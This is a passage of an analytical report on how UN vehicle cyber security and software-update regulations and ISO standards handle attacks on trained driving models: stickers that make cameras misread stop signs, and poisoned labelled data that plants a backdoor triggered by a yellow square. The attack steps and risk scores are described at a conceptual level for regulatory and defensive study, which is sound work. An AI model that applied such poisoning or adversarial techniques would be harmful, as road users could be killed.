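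Such a test also can't measure how safe the car is in normal use. A 30% failure rate on images that an algorithm designed to defeat the model doesn't indicate the model's failure rate per kilometre. Some of the failures may involve patterns that could not occur naturally or be printed. A careful developer would therefore keep the plausible patterns, print them, and drive a complete vehicle past them to see whether it stops. If it doesn't, the developer has moved a scenario from unknown to known and can start working on a mitigation. Even if no search finds a failure, a better search might still find one.

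### The revision of ISO 21448

ISO is working on a second edition of the SOTIF standard, which will replace the 2022 edition. The revision began on 14 October 2025 under the ISO working group on functional safety, according to *Road vehicles*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards institute. ISO lists the revision as project 93071, which reached stage 20.20, the start of study of a working draft, on 3 July 2026.

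The scope listed for the ISO working draft has the same exclusions as the 2022 edition, including cybersecurity threats and feature abuse. This is weak evidence about the final text, because ISO may have carried the old scope over when it opened the project, and the equivalent text changed between the 2021 draft and the 2022 edition.

Voting on the draft standard opened in January 2021, and ISO published the standard seventeen months later, in June 2022. The revision had not yet reached the voting stage in July 2026. If it takes as long from that stage, a new edition is unlikely before 2028.

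## What the UN cyber security regulation requires, threat by threat

A manufacturer can leave attackers out of its SOTIF work, but it must address them to sell cars in the European Union. UN Regulation No. 155 has applied there to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to run a cyber security management system (CSMS) and show an authority that it works. Its Annex 5 lists about thirty kinds of threat, with mitigations. The edition in the Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), includes amendments up to January 2025.

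### Approving the company, then the car

The authority first assesses the manufacturer, which submits documents describing its CSMS, signs a declaration that the necessary processes are in place, and demonstrates them. The authority then issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It can check again at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. The processes must cover development, production and the years after production ends, until no vehicle of that type is in use.

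A manufacturer with a valid certificate can apply for approval of a vehicle type. It must identify the vehicle's critical elements and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers how they interact with each other and with outside systems. It must then put proportionate mitigations in place and test whether they work. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle.

The authority's own test verifies only that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. The manufacturer is responsible for testing whether those measures are effective, and the authority must refuse approval if that testing was insufficient. The authority tests only a sample of the measures, focusing on the risks that the assessment rated high.

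The manufacturer rates the risks itself, usually with the TARA method of ISO/SAE 21434, and its rating can greatly affect whether the authority tests a particular defence. Suppose a manufacturer documents 60 measures, 12 of them against high risks, and the authority has time to test 15. The authority tests all 12 and picks three of the other 48 at random. It will then test a defence against altered signs if the manufacturer rated that risk as high, but has only about a 6% chance of testing it if the manufacturer rated the risk as low.

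The Vehicle Certification Agency describes the regulation as audit based and says its assessors examine management systems and interview the people involved. Regulation No. 155 sets no limit on how often a car may misread a sign that has been tampered with, whereas a conventional vehicle regulation might set a maximum stopping distance for a laboratory to measure.

Each authority decides for itself how much is enough. Before it grants its first approval, it has to upload its methods and criteria, including its minimum performance levels, to DETA, a secure UN database. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. Some countries may therefore have thresholds for attacks on trained models, but outsiders can't look them up.

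The authority that certifies the company can be different from the one that approves the car. This could matter for the two example cases, because the rules for accepting labelled data are mainly part of the company's processes, while a defence against altered signs is part of the vehicle. Germany reported one such split in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks work on UN vehicle rules. Germany, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK have proposed that a single authority do both jobs. Industry associations object that manufacturers would then need several approvals of the same management system. A UN working group discussed the matter in September 2026 but did not reach consensus.

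After approval, the manufacturer must continually monitor its vehicles, using vehicle data and logs, and keep its risk assessment current. At least once a year, it must report the results to the authority, including any new attacks, and confirm that its mitigations are still effective. When a threat needs a response, the manufacturer must mitigate it "within a reasonable timeframe". The regulation sets no specific limit, but the timeframe should be hours for the sign in the earlier example, which caused 160 failures a day.

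The vehicle must also support forensic analysis of attacks, but the regulation doesn't list the data to record. If a sticker was used to alter a road sign, a stored camera image would at least show the sticker, unlike a log of only the labels the system assigned to signs.

### The altered sign in Annex 5

Part A of Annex 5 describes the threats, Part B lists mitigations for the vehicle, and Part C lists mitigations for systems outside it, such as the manufacturer's servers. A manufacturer has to consider every threat in Part A and apply the listed mitigations that are relevant to the risks it finds. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must use another appropriate one.

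The table shows the entries closest to the two example cases. The last two columns are a judgement about how well each threat description fits.

| Entry | Threat | Listed mitigation | Altered sign | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Staff misuse their access to vehicle-related data on back-end servers | Controls against insider attacks | No fit | Partial fit |
| 3.3 | An outsider reaches such data over the internet | Controls against unauthorised access | No fit | Partial fit |
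| 4.1 | An impostor sends false messages, for example as another vehicle (V2X) or a satellite | The vehicle verifies the authenticity and integrity of messages | Poor fit | No fit |
| 6.1 | The vehicle accepts information from an untrusted source | As for 4.1 | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| 12.3 | Someone alters software before an otherwise intact update | Secure update procedures | No fit | Good fit if the model arrives in an update |
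| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Poor fit | No fit |
| 20.3 | Someone tampers with data to get round a monitoring system | Access control, and possibly comparing data from different sources | Poor fit | No fit |
| 27.1 | Hardware or software that someone engineered to enable an attack | Good practice in software and hardware development | No fit | Good fit |
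| 32.1 | Physical manipulation, including of the information a sensor collects | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access | Closest fit | No fit |

Entry 32.1 gives the example of using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox's Hall effect sensor, which measures a magnetic field. The sensor still measures correctly, but the magnet has changed the field. Similarly, a camera can take an accurate picture of a sign that someone has altered with a sticker.

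But the entry comes under the heading of physical manipulation of systems, and a person using the magnet needs physical access to the vehicle, whereas nobody touches the vehicle when a sign is altered. The mitigation fits even less well. Part B pairs entry 32.1 with measures against unauthorised access, but an attacker who puts a sticker on a sign does not access anything the manufacturer could secure. Part B's description of the entry also mentions only manipulated hardware, not sensor information.

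Entry 16.3, on interference with sensors, describes the lidar attacks better, but its listed mitigation is also of little use against them. It consists of security controls for systems with remote access, which suit a remote key or a charging point but do not stop a laser pulse. A manufacturer could instead use pulse fingerprinting, or software that recognises implausible lidar data and slows the car down. Either would count as "another appropriate mitigation" if the authority accepts it.

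The entries on false messages are written for cases where a genuine sender can prove its identity. A roadside transmitter can sign its messages, and the car can reject any message without a valid signature. Ordinary traffic signs have no signature, so a car that applied this rule to them would reject them all. The wording of entry 6.1, about information from an untrusted source, would also describe the printed instructions that misled GPT-4o in the robot tests. However, its heading refers to messages over communication channels, and a printed sign at the roadside is a communication channel only in a loose sense.

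The most useful advice for the altered-sign case is elsewhere in the annex, under entries 20.3 and 20.4, which cover falsifying a vehicle's records, for example to lower its mileage. Part B lists the usual access controls and notes that correlating data from different sources could mitigate "data manipulation attacks on sensors or transmitted data". For a traffic sign, the second source could be a stored map, an earlier drive past the same junction or the behaviour of other traffic.

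How much the comparison helps depends on whether the sources fail together. If the car drives on only when both the sign reading and the map are wrong,

$$P(\text{drives on})=P(\text{sign misread})\cdot P(\text{map wrong}\mid\text{sign misread})$$

Suppose a sticker on a stop sign fools the camera 80% of the time and the map lacks 2% of stop signs. If the two errors are independent, the car drives on in 1.6% of approaches. If the model that reads the camera images also built the map while the sticker was in place, the probability that the map lacks the sign could be close to one. Annex 5 doesn't mention independence. Its advice is also worded as optional ("could be mitigated"), and a manufacturer that looks up only the mitigation for entry 32.1 will not find it.

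### The poisoned data set in Annex 5

Entry 27.1 comes under the heading that parts or supplies "could be compromised to permit vehicles to be attacked". The finished backdoored model fits well, because it is software that someone engineered to enable an attack. It is less clear whether the delivery of labelled images fits. The images are a supply in the everyday sense, but the entry's example mentions only hardware and software, and the images never go into the car.

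The listed mitigation is to follow cyber security best practices for software and hardware development. This could include signed labels, a second labeller or a test database prepared by an independent team, if the profession regards these as best practice. A developer could also read the mitigation as requiring only ordinary code review and secure programming, which would not detect the planted images.

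Entry 12.3 fits a backdoored model that reaches existing cars over the air. It describes software that is manipulated before the update, even though the update process is intact. The listed mitigation is secure update procedures, which is odd because those procedures already work and deliver the manipulated file unchanged. The manufacturer would have to look for the manipulation earlier, during data collection and training.

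Whether the entries on back-end servers apply depends on where the attacker works. If an intruder edits fleet recordings on the manufacturer's server, entry 3.3 applies fairly directly, since the recordings are vehicle-related data and the intruder has compromised them. It is less clear whether the entries cover the labelling supplier's own computers, because the annex puts these entries under servers "related to vehicles in the field". Entry 3.1 covers insiders, and the mitigation is to limit what staff can do. But labellers have to be able to assign labels, so such limits would not stop a dishonest labeller from assigning wrong ones.

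The clauses on suppliers, outside the annex, give an authority a firmer basis for asking about the data. The manufacturer must manage supplier-related risks for the vehicle type and show how its CSMS handles dependencies on contracted suppliers and service providers. The authority checks whether the manufacturer has collected and verified the necessary information through the supply chain. A labelling company is plainly a contracted supplier. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under the regulation, and the Vehicle Certification Agency explains that they therefore have to identify which suppliers could introduce a risk and pass security requirements down to them. The UN's interpretation guidance suggests using contracts for this.

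Contracts don't help with a pretrained model that an engineer downloads from a public platform, or with images from an anonymous contributor. The regulation's clause on dependencies mentions contracted suppliers, but the separate duty to manage "supplier-related risks" is broader and might cover a free download.

An April 2026 presentation by the UK, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), points out another gap. A company that operates a fleet of automated vehicles is the manufacturer's customer, so the supplier clauses don't cover it, and an attack on the operator could lead to unauthorised requests to the vehicles. The UK was concerned with remote operation, but the same reasoning would apply to an operator whose vehicles send back recordings for training, because an intruder there could poison the data.

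### Components, functions and "other relevant" threats

The regulation does not mention machine learning or training data. It defines cyber security as the protection of vehicles and their functions against "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A manufacturer could argue that this definition excludes a road sign altered with a sticker, because the vehicle's camera and computer still work as designed and no electronic component has been threatened.

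The regulation's other definitions support a broader reading. A threat is a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a person or an organisation. A vulnerability is a weakness of an asset or mitigation that a threat can exploit. The model runs on an electronic component, and its sensitivity to stickers is a weakness that the attacker exploits to affect a vehicle function. None of the definitions requires the attacker to touch the car or enter a network. Annex 5 also includes false satellite signals and the magnet, which both work by changing what the vehicle senses. The broader reading seems better, but the regulation leaves "cyber threat" and "cyber-attack" undefined, so the narrow reading is not absurd.

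Because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, the narrow reading would let a manufacturer call the altered sign a cybersecurity threat when applying ISO 21448 and then deny that it is one under Regulation No. 155. No team would then have to deal with it. An authority has some grounds for rejecting this reading. Its assessors must have specific knowledge of automotive risk assessment, and a footnote in the regulation lists the 2019 SOTIF specification as an example, alongside ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434. The footnote doesn't make SOTIF work compulsory, but an assessor with that background should notice when both assessments omit a risk.

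The poisoned-data case raises less doubt on this point, because someone deliberately planted the backdoor, and it is inside an electronic component once the model is in the car.

A manufacturer must consider relevant threats even if Annex 5 does not list them. Its processes have to take account of the listed threats "and other relevant threats", and its assessment of a vehicle type must include "any other relevant risk". Researchers have been publishing attacks on stop signs since 2017, and a manufacturer whose cars obey traffic signs would have difficulty explaining why such attacks are irrelevant. Poisoned data would be similarly hard to dismiss, because backdoors have been planted in sign detectors and driving models. The regulation can therefore cover both stop sign attacks and poisoned data without an amendment.

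They don't settle how much work is enough. Imagine three manufacturers that all consider altered signs:

- The first cites the study of production cars in which 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack failed, and rates the risk as low.
- The second prints a dozen published sticker patterns and drives a car past them.
- The third hires specialists, gives them the model's weights and several weeks, and tests whatever stickers they produce.

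All three manufacturers have considered the risk. An authority could tell the first that its testing was insufficient, since the other two combinations worked every time. But the regulation doesn't specify a success rate, number of patterns or level of attacker knowledge to compare the work against. It has no such benchmarks for poisoned data either. One manufacturer might accept a supplier's written assurance, while another might have a second company relabel thousands of images.

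The authority also has a stronger legal position on threats listed in Part A. Under the regulation, a risk assessment is inadequate if the manufacturer did not consider all the risks related to those threats. If a manufacturer leaves out an unlisted threat, the authority first has to establish that the threat was relevant.

Leaving such details open makes sense, because a fixed set of test stickers would soon be out of date and manufacturers could train their models to recognise exactly those stickers. The lidar researchers got past pulse fingerprinting by adapting their attack to it, and a regulation takes much longer to change than an attack. A rule could instead specify the procedure, for example by requiring an independent team to attack the model with a stated amount of access and time. That would let authorities compare manufacturers without prescribing a defence, although the results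 would depend on the team's skill.

### A retrained model under Regulation No. 156

If a manufacturer finds that stickers cause its model to make errors, the natural remedy is to retrain the model and send the new version to the fleet. *UN Regulation No. 156*, which governs such updates, requires a software update management system, again with a certificate valid for at most three years, and approval of each vehicle type that permits updates.

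The regulation defines software as the part of an electronic control system that "consists of digital data and instruction". The weights of a model in a car are digital data in such a system, so replacing them is a software update even if the code stays the same. The training images are not part of the control system, and the regulation doesn't cover them directly.

The table shows how the main requirements apply to a retrained sign-recognition model. The last column covers the case in which the training data contained planted images, as in the earlier worked example.

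| Requirement | Ordinary retrained model | Model with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Identify each software version and keep data for checking its integrity | The manufacturer records a version number and a hash of the file | The hash matches, because nobody changed the file after training |
| Assess the effect on approved systems, and whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle | Engineers decide whether the new model needs a new assessment | The same decision, since nobody knows about the backdoor |
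| Confirm that the update has passed verification and validation | The model passes the manufacturer's tests | It reads 97.9% of ordinary signs correctly and passes |
| Protect the update from manipulation before and during delivery | A digital signature protects the file | The signature protects the backdoored file |
| Identify the target vehicles | The manufacturer keeps a list of cars | The list later shows which cars need a clean model |

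The regulation protects the update well against someone who changes the file after training, and it helps with the repair, but it adds little protection against data that an attacker altered before training. One clause requires the manufacturer to show that its processes for verifying and validating software functionality and code are appropriate. An authority could argue that a process for testing models does not meet this requirement if the test images come from the same supplier as the training images.

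If an update fails or is interrupted, a car must also be able to return to the previous software version or enter a safe state. A backdoored model installs successfully, so this requirement doesn't apply to it. The manufacturer may still be able to resend the old version if it is clean.

Deciding whether retraining affects the type approval is harder. The manufacturer has to consider whether the update changes the parameters that define an approved system, whether it adds or alters functions, and whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle. Retraining may change none of those parameters, and the system's function is still to recognise traffic signs, but any image could now produce a different output. Ullrich and colleagues observed that, after fine-tuning, validation of the old weights doesn't carry over to the new ones. On that view, the earlier test results rarely cover the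 retrained model, and the manufacturer should repeat at least some of the tests after each retraining.

A UN text on AI in regulated vehicle systems, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, supports this view. It treats a retrained model as a new system version that needs new validation, verification and assessment, then a controlled update under Regulation No. 156. It also rules out vehicles learning gradually on the road. The summary doesn't give a test for when the authority itself must examine the new model.

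If the manufacturer reports a modification that affects technical performance, the authority can accept it under the existing approval or demand a further test report. Regulation No. 155 similarly requires manufacturers to report changes that affect a vehicle's technical performance with respect to cyber security. Retraining could be such a change, because a model that reads faded signs better may also be easier or harder to fool with stickers. The manufacturer will not know which unless it repeats the attack tests on the new weights.

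Authorities can trace approved software through an identifier called the RXSWIN, where the X stands for the number of the relevant UN regulation. The manufacturer keeps an auditable register of the software versions covered by each identifier, with their hashes. The identifier has to change only if a modification leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars can therefore have the same RXSWIN but run differently trained models if the manufacturer judged that the retraining did not affect the approval, though the difference would still appear in the register.

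A later set of amendments, the 01 series, made these identifiers mandatory where they apply. Under April 2026, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a proposed update to the non-mandatory guidance on Regulation No. 156. The update would align the guidance with the 01 series and refer to ISO 24089, the standard for software update engineering.

### How authorities assess AI

There is little public evidence of how authorities apply the two regulations to trained models, and most of it comes from discussions between governments. The approval documents go into DETA, so an outsider cannot easily find out whether an authority has ever refused to approve a vehicle because of an adversarial example, or asked who labelled a manufacturer's images.

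A proposal from the UK and Germany to the World Forum in March 2025 dealt with AI in general and did not single out attacks. Manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but the authorities and the technical services they rely on "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop such systems, according to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2025). An authority with no agreed way to audit a model's training probably has no agreed way to check the training data for planted images either.

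The World Forum responded by setting up an informal working group on AI. In January 2026 the group reported progress on definitions and a collection of use cases to GRVA, the UN working party responsible for automated and connected vehicles (*Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*, 2026). Canada's representative welcomed the work but warned the experts not to consider regulation mature enough. In March 2026, a year after the British and German proposal, Sweden's representative told the World Forum that, in the longer term, it would need to clarify how approval authorities and technical services should assess the use of AI.

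The working party has received some more specific guidance. Its documents for January 2025, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*, include a guideline from the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, on deriving AI security requirements for vehicles and evaluating them in practice. In September 2025 the working party received a guidance proposal on assessing the data sets behind automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025). Both documents are relevant to the altered-sign and poisoned-data cases, but neither changes what Regulation No. 155 requires.

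### The proposed refresh of Annex 5

In September 2025 the UK told the UN's informal working group on cyber security and software updates that Regulation No. 155 had two gaps, one concerning software development and the other concerning automated vehicles whose operation an outside organisation oversees (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025). In April 2026 the UK followed up on the second gap by proposing changes to the threat and mitigation tables in Annex 5. As summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the changes dealt with false messages, code injection, malware and similar attacks through communication channels, and did not mention trained models.

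At its meeting on 3 September 2026, the group did not get to the proposals on remote operation. It instead invited participants to consider "a general refresh of Annex 5", according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026). The minutes contain no description of what a refresh would cover, no deadline and no mention of machine learning.

The invitation had produced no public result by late November 2026. The session report on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) for GRVA's meeting of 14 to 18 September does not list a revision of Annex 5 among the working group's current activities. At that meeting, GRVA adopted guidance on vehicles that a second company has converted and a draft amendment clarifying the scope of Regulation No. 155. The World Forum is due to consider both in March 2027. The papers for the working group's next session, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) dates to 20 November,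 cover the approval of components and the rules on software identifiers. The group's draft terms of reference run until November 2029, so it has time to update the annex if members want to.

An earlier amendment to Regulation No. 155 suggests how long this could take. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records that in May 2022 SAE International proposed clarifying the authentication of satellite navigation messages. In June 2023 all 35 countries present voted for the amendment that improved the examples for false messages, and it entered into force in January 2024. Changing a few examples took twenty months, and at that pace a proposal on trained models submitted in early 2027 would take effect in late 2028.

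The same episode shows that the wording of an example can matter. In January 2023 SAE's expert told GRVA that Annex 5 could restrict how manufacturers design their vehicles, depending on how authorities interpreted it (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023). The concern was that authorities might treat cryptographic authentication, one good defence against false messages, as the only acceptable one. An entry on altered signs could cause the same problem if it named adversarial training as the mitigation. A manufacturer might then train against older sticker attacks and neglect map data. An entry that described the threat but left the choice of defence open would avoid this problem and still require every manufacturer to consider altered signs explicitly, although it would not determine how many attacks a car has to withstand.

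## How a threat analysis scores an altered sign and a poisoned data set

Under UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer's own risk ratings influence which defences an authority tests. Manufacturers usually produce these ratings with the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) method in ISO/SAE 21434.

The regulation does not require this method, but the Vehicle Certification Agency says the regulation's requirements "can be closely mapped" to the standard. Oberti, Abrate and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance*, argue that designing systems to the standard gives confidence that they follow the principles behind the regulation. A TARA is therefore useful evidence for approval, but an authority can still find it inadequate. The standard also sets no threshold at which a company must act on a risk, as Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci point out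 in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*. Two companies can find the same risk in the same kind of part and treat it differently.

### From asset to treatment

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list seven activities in a TARA. The table applies them to the altered-sign case.

| Activity | What the analyst records | Altered-sign case |
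|---|---|---|
| Asset identification | Something of value, the property to protect, and the harm to road users if it is lost (the damage scenario) | The integrity of the sign name that perception passes to planning; the car enters a junction without stopping and hits a cyclist |
| Threat scenario identification | What could compromise that property | Someone alters a stop sign so that the model gives the wrong name |
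| Impact rating | Negligible, moderate, major or severe | Severe |
| Attack path analysis | The attacker's deliberate actions, in order | Design a pattern, test it on a car, print it, stick it on a sign |
| Attack feasibility rating | Very low, low, medium or high | Depends on the method and assumptions |
| Risk value determination | A number from 1 to 5, from impact and feasibility | 2 to 5 |
| Risk treatment decision | Avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk | For example, compare signs with a map |

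ISO/SAE 21434 defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic" that can lead to undesirable behaviour. The model's sensitivity to stickers fits this definition, even if its code contains no errors.

Choosing the asset takes more care because ISO (2021) limits the standard to electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles, including their components and interfaces. A road sign is part of the car's surroundings, so the analyst has to choose an asset inside the car, such as the sign name. An analyst who works through the car's hardware might list the camera and its data cable, protect both with encryption, and never consider the sign. Encryption would not prevent an attack with a sticker, because the sticker alters the sign and leaves the camera's data intact.

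Analysts rate impact separately for safety, financial, operational and privacy damage. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the safety rating comes from the severity scale in ISO 26262. A car that runs an altered sign can cause a fatal side collision at a junction, so a safety rating of "severe" is appropriate, even if most junctions are empty when this happens.

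### The example scales for feasibility and risk

Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating how feasible an attack is, but the standard doesn't prescribe one. The most detailed is based on attack potential and comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The analyst scores the attack on five factors and adds up the scores, so an easy attack has a low total. Breier and Hou list the same point values as *Risk Assessment Graphs* by Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023).

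| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 1 month 4; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

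A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The second method uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams in many industries use to rank software vulnerabilities:

$$E=8.22\cdot V\cdot C\cdot P\cdot U$$

Here $V$ is the attack vector (network, adjacent, local or physical), $C$ the attack's complexity, $P$ the privileges the attacker needs and $U$ any action required from a user. Each condition has a fixed weight, which is higher if the condition makes the attack easier. Feasibility is very low if $E$ is 1.05 or less. Breier and Hou calculate that $E$ can reach 3.89 for a network attack but only 0.91 for a physical one, so every physical attack gets the lowest rating.

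The third method rates feasibility by the attack vector alone. A network attack is rated high, an adjacent attack medium, a local attack low and a physical attack very low.

The analyst then combines feasibility with impact, for example using the risk matrix from Annex H, which Unger and colleagues reproduce:

| Feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
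| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Annex H also has an example formula for the risk value, $R=1+I\cdot F$, where $I$ and $F$ are numbers for impact and feasibility. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (Mairaj ud din and Ahmed, 2026) calculates $I\cdot F$ as 4 for a severe impact with high feasibility and 2 for a severe impact with low feasibility. This gives risk values of 5 and 3, the same as in the matrix.

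### The altered sign: from 5 down to 2

Suppose the attacker owns a car of the target model. They calculate patterns on a public sign-recognition model, test them on their own car, and within a month find one that works. This takes an expert but no secret information. Anyone can reach a roadside sign at night, so the window of opportunity is rated easy. The only equipment needed is a computer, a printer and the car. The total is $4+6+0+1+0=11$, which means high feasibility and, with a severe impact, a risk value of 5.

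The table varies these assumptions. The points are judgements, and another analyst could defend different ones.

| Assumption | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High | 5 |
| Needs restricted information, such as a supplier's document | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| The same, but a public tool makes an expert unnecessary | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High | 5 |
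| Needs the confidential model weights | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 18 | Medium | 4 |
| Baseline, but takes up to six months | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low | 3 |
| Needs six months and the weights | 17 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 31 | Very low | 2 |
| Copies a pattern that someone has published for this car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High | 5 |

Changing the knowledge level by one step changes the rating, and a one-step change in expertise can reverse that. Time has the largest effect, because the points rise from 4 to 17 once an attack takes more than a month. If an attack takes five weeks instead of four, the risk therefore falls from 5 to 3, although the car is hardly any safer.

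Mairaj ud din and Ahmed found a similar effect for an attack that feeds false lane-position data into a car's internal network. One version required confidential design data and scored 21 points (low feasibility). They then built a version that extracted the information it needed from recorded network traffic. This version scored 8 points (high feasibility) and pushed the simulated car just as far out of its lane.

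When several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard gives the example of using the highest feasibility among them. A manufacturer therefore can't choose the table row for an attacker who needs the confidential weights if another attacker could succeed without them. Whether an attack without the weights would work depends on the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues found one production car that altered signs reliably fooled, and high feasibility seems justified for that car. A manufacturer could argue for a lower rating for a car that withstood all their attacks, but ten or so failed attempts are weak evidence of what someone could find in a month.

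The weights may also be less secret than the manufacturer thinks. Breier and Hou note that attackers can recover a model's parameters from physical traces such as a chip's power consumption, and they recommend rating knowledge as public unless evidence shows that nobody can extract it from a purchased unit. This would lower the knowledge score in the fourth row from 7 points to 0. If the extraction required specialised equipment, which scores 4 points, the total would be 15 and the rating would still be medium.

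The other two methods can give very different answers for the same stickers.

| Method | How the analyst classifies the sticker | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | Baseline, 11 points | High | 5 |
| Attack vector | Physical | Very low | 2 |
| Attack vector | Adjacent | Medium | 4 |
| CVSS | Physical, high complexity: $E=0.52$ | Very low | 2 |
| CVSS | Adjacent, high complexity: $E=1.62$ | Above very low | At least 3 |

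The attack-vector method has no suitable category for a sticker on a road sign. In CVSS, "physical" refers to physical access to the vulnerable component, and this attacker never goes near the car, though an analyst in a hurry might choose the category because a sticker is a physical object. "Adjacent" refers to an attack from a nearby or shared network, and the sticker uses no network. Rating remote attacks higher makes sense because a remote attacker can reach many vehicles without being present. The same is true of someone who puts up a sticker and goes home, so by that reasoning the sticker should rank near the top of the scale.

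Costantino and colleagues cite a study which concluded that the three methods are neither equivalent nor interchangeable. Even attack-potential scores depend on the scale. Costantino and colleagues use an electric window as their own example, and replace the points in Annex G with a scale of 1 to 4 for each of the five factors. On that scale, with the same assumptions about the attacker, the baseline sticker attack scores 9, which means medium feasibility and a risk of 4.

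### The poisoned data: an asset outside the car

In the poisoned-data case, the attacker tampers with images on a labelling supplier's computers. ISO/SAE 21434 allows analysts to consider systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, but they are outside its scope. The analyst can still bring the attack within scope by choosing the model's weights in the car as the asset and their integrity as the property to protect. The damage scenario is the same as for the altered sign. The attack path starts at the supplier, passes through training and release, and ends when someone shows the yellow square to a car.

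Suppose a labeller plants the images within a month. They need to be proficient and know some restricted details of the project, but their job gives them access and a computer. The table shows how much the score depends on two assumptions.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller, counting only working time | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High | 5 |
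| Labeller, counting the wait for the model's release | 19 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 26 | Very low | 2 |
| Outside intruder, well-protected supplier | 4 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 23 | Low | 3 |
| Outside intruder, poorly protected supplier | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 14 | Medium | 4 |

Elapsed time covers finding a weakness and developing and applying an exploit. An analyst who takes this literally could include the year or more before the model reaches the road. The risk value of the same labeller's attack would then drop from the highest to the lowest possible for a severe impact. Counting only working time seems more sensible, because waiting takes no effort and the attacker can do other things in the meantime. The delay makes the attack less certain to succeed, since the manufacturer may recheck or discard the images, but the five factors don't include the probability of success.

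The attack-vector method is no clearer here. If the intruder poisons the data by breaking into the supplier over the internet, the vector could be "network", which gives a risk of 5. If a labeller poisons it at a desk, the vector could be "local", which gives a risk of 3, though neither vector describes a route into the car.

Someone could also have planted the images before the manufacturer defined the vehicle whose risks it is now assessing, because a developer can reuse a data set for several models. A TARA is then too late to prevent the tampering, but it can still prompt the manufacturer to recheck stored data.

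The impact scale doesn't account for how many cars an attack affects. An attack that could kill one cyclist is already rated severe, and a backdoor in 100,000 cars gets the same rating. Breier and Hou address a similar problem with secret keys by asking whether one successful attack would help against other units. If it would, and the impact is major or severe, they require test results before the manufacturer can claim that the attack is difficult. A backdoored model clearly affects other units, but Breier and Hou designed their rules for attacks on a car's electronic hardware and say that sensor spoofing and supply-chain manipulation each need their own interpretation of feasibility.

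The manufacturer also depends on what the supplier knows. Oberti and colleagues report that companies share the details of their TARAs unevenly along the supply chain and often don't disclose the complete vehicle architecture. A labelling company that has never seen the damage scenario has no particular reason to guard its stop-sign labels more carefully than its labels for trees. The manufacturer can specify the extra protection under the standard's Clause 7, which covers how customer and supplier divide security work.

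### Attempts to extend the method to AI

One approach is to analyse a larger system. *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, a study by Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues from the French research project PRISSMA, does this for automated transport that uses AI. Its reference system includes the AI developer, the computers on which developers gather training data and build models, and the repository that supplies model updates, so the poisoned-data case is within the scope of the analysis. But its table of data to protect includes sensor data and AI software, but not training data. An analyst who worked only from that table could still overlook the planted images.

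Another approach is to measure the attacker's effort instead of estimating it. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, ran a backdoor attack on a classifier for German road signs. They poisoned half the training images and gave every poisoned image the same label. Accuracy was 94% with the original data set and 6% with the poisoned one. Training and attack together took about 17 minutes on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, and they counted 21 steps the attacker had to complete. They took several of their measures, such as attack time and the attacker's knowledge, from *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020).

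They concluded that they could not combine seconds, memory use and steps into one value for effort, so they report each separately. This challenges the attack-potential method, which adds time, expertise and equipment. Annex G makes the addition possible by assigning points to each, but somebody had to decide that six months of work scores almost three times as many points as expert-level skill.

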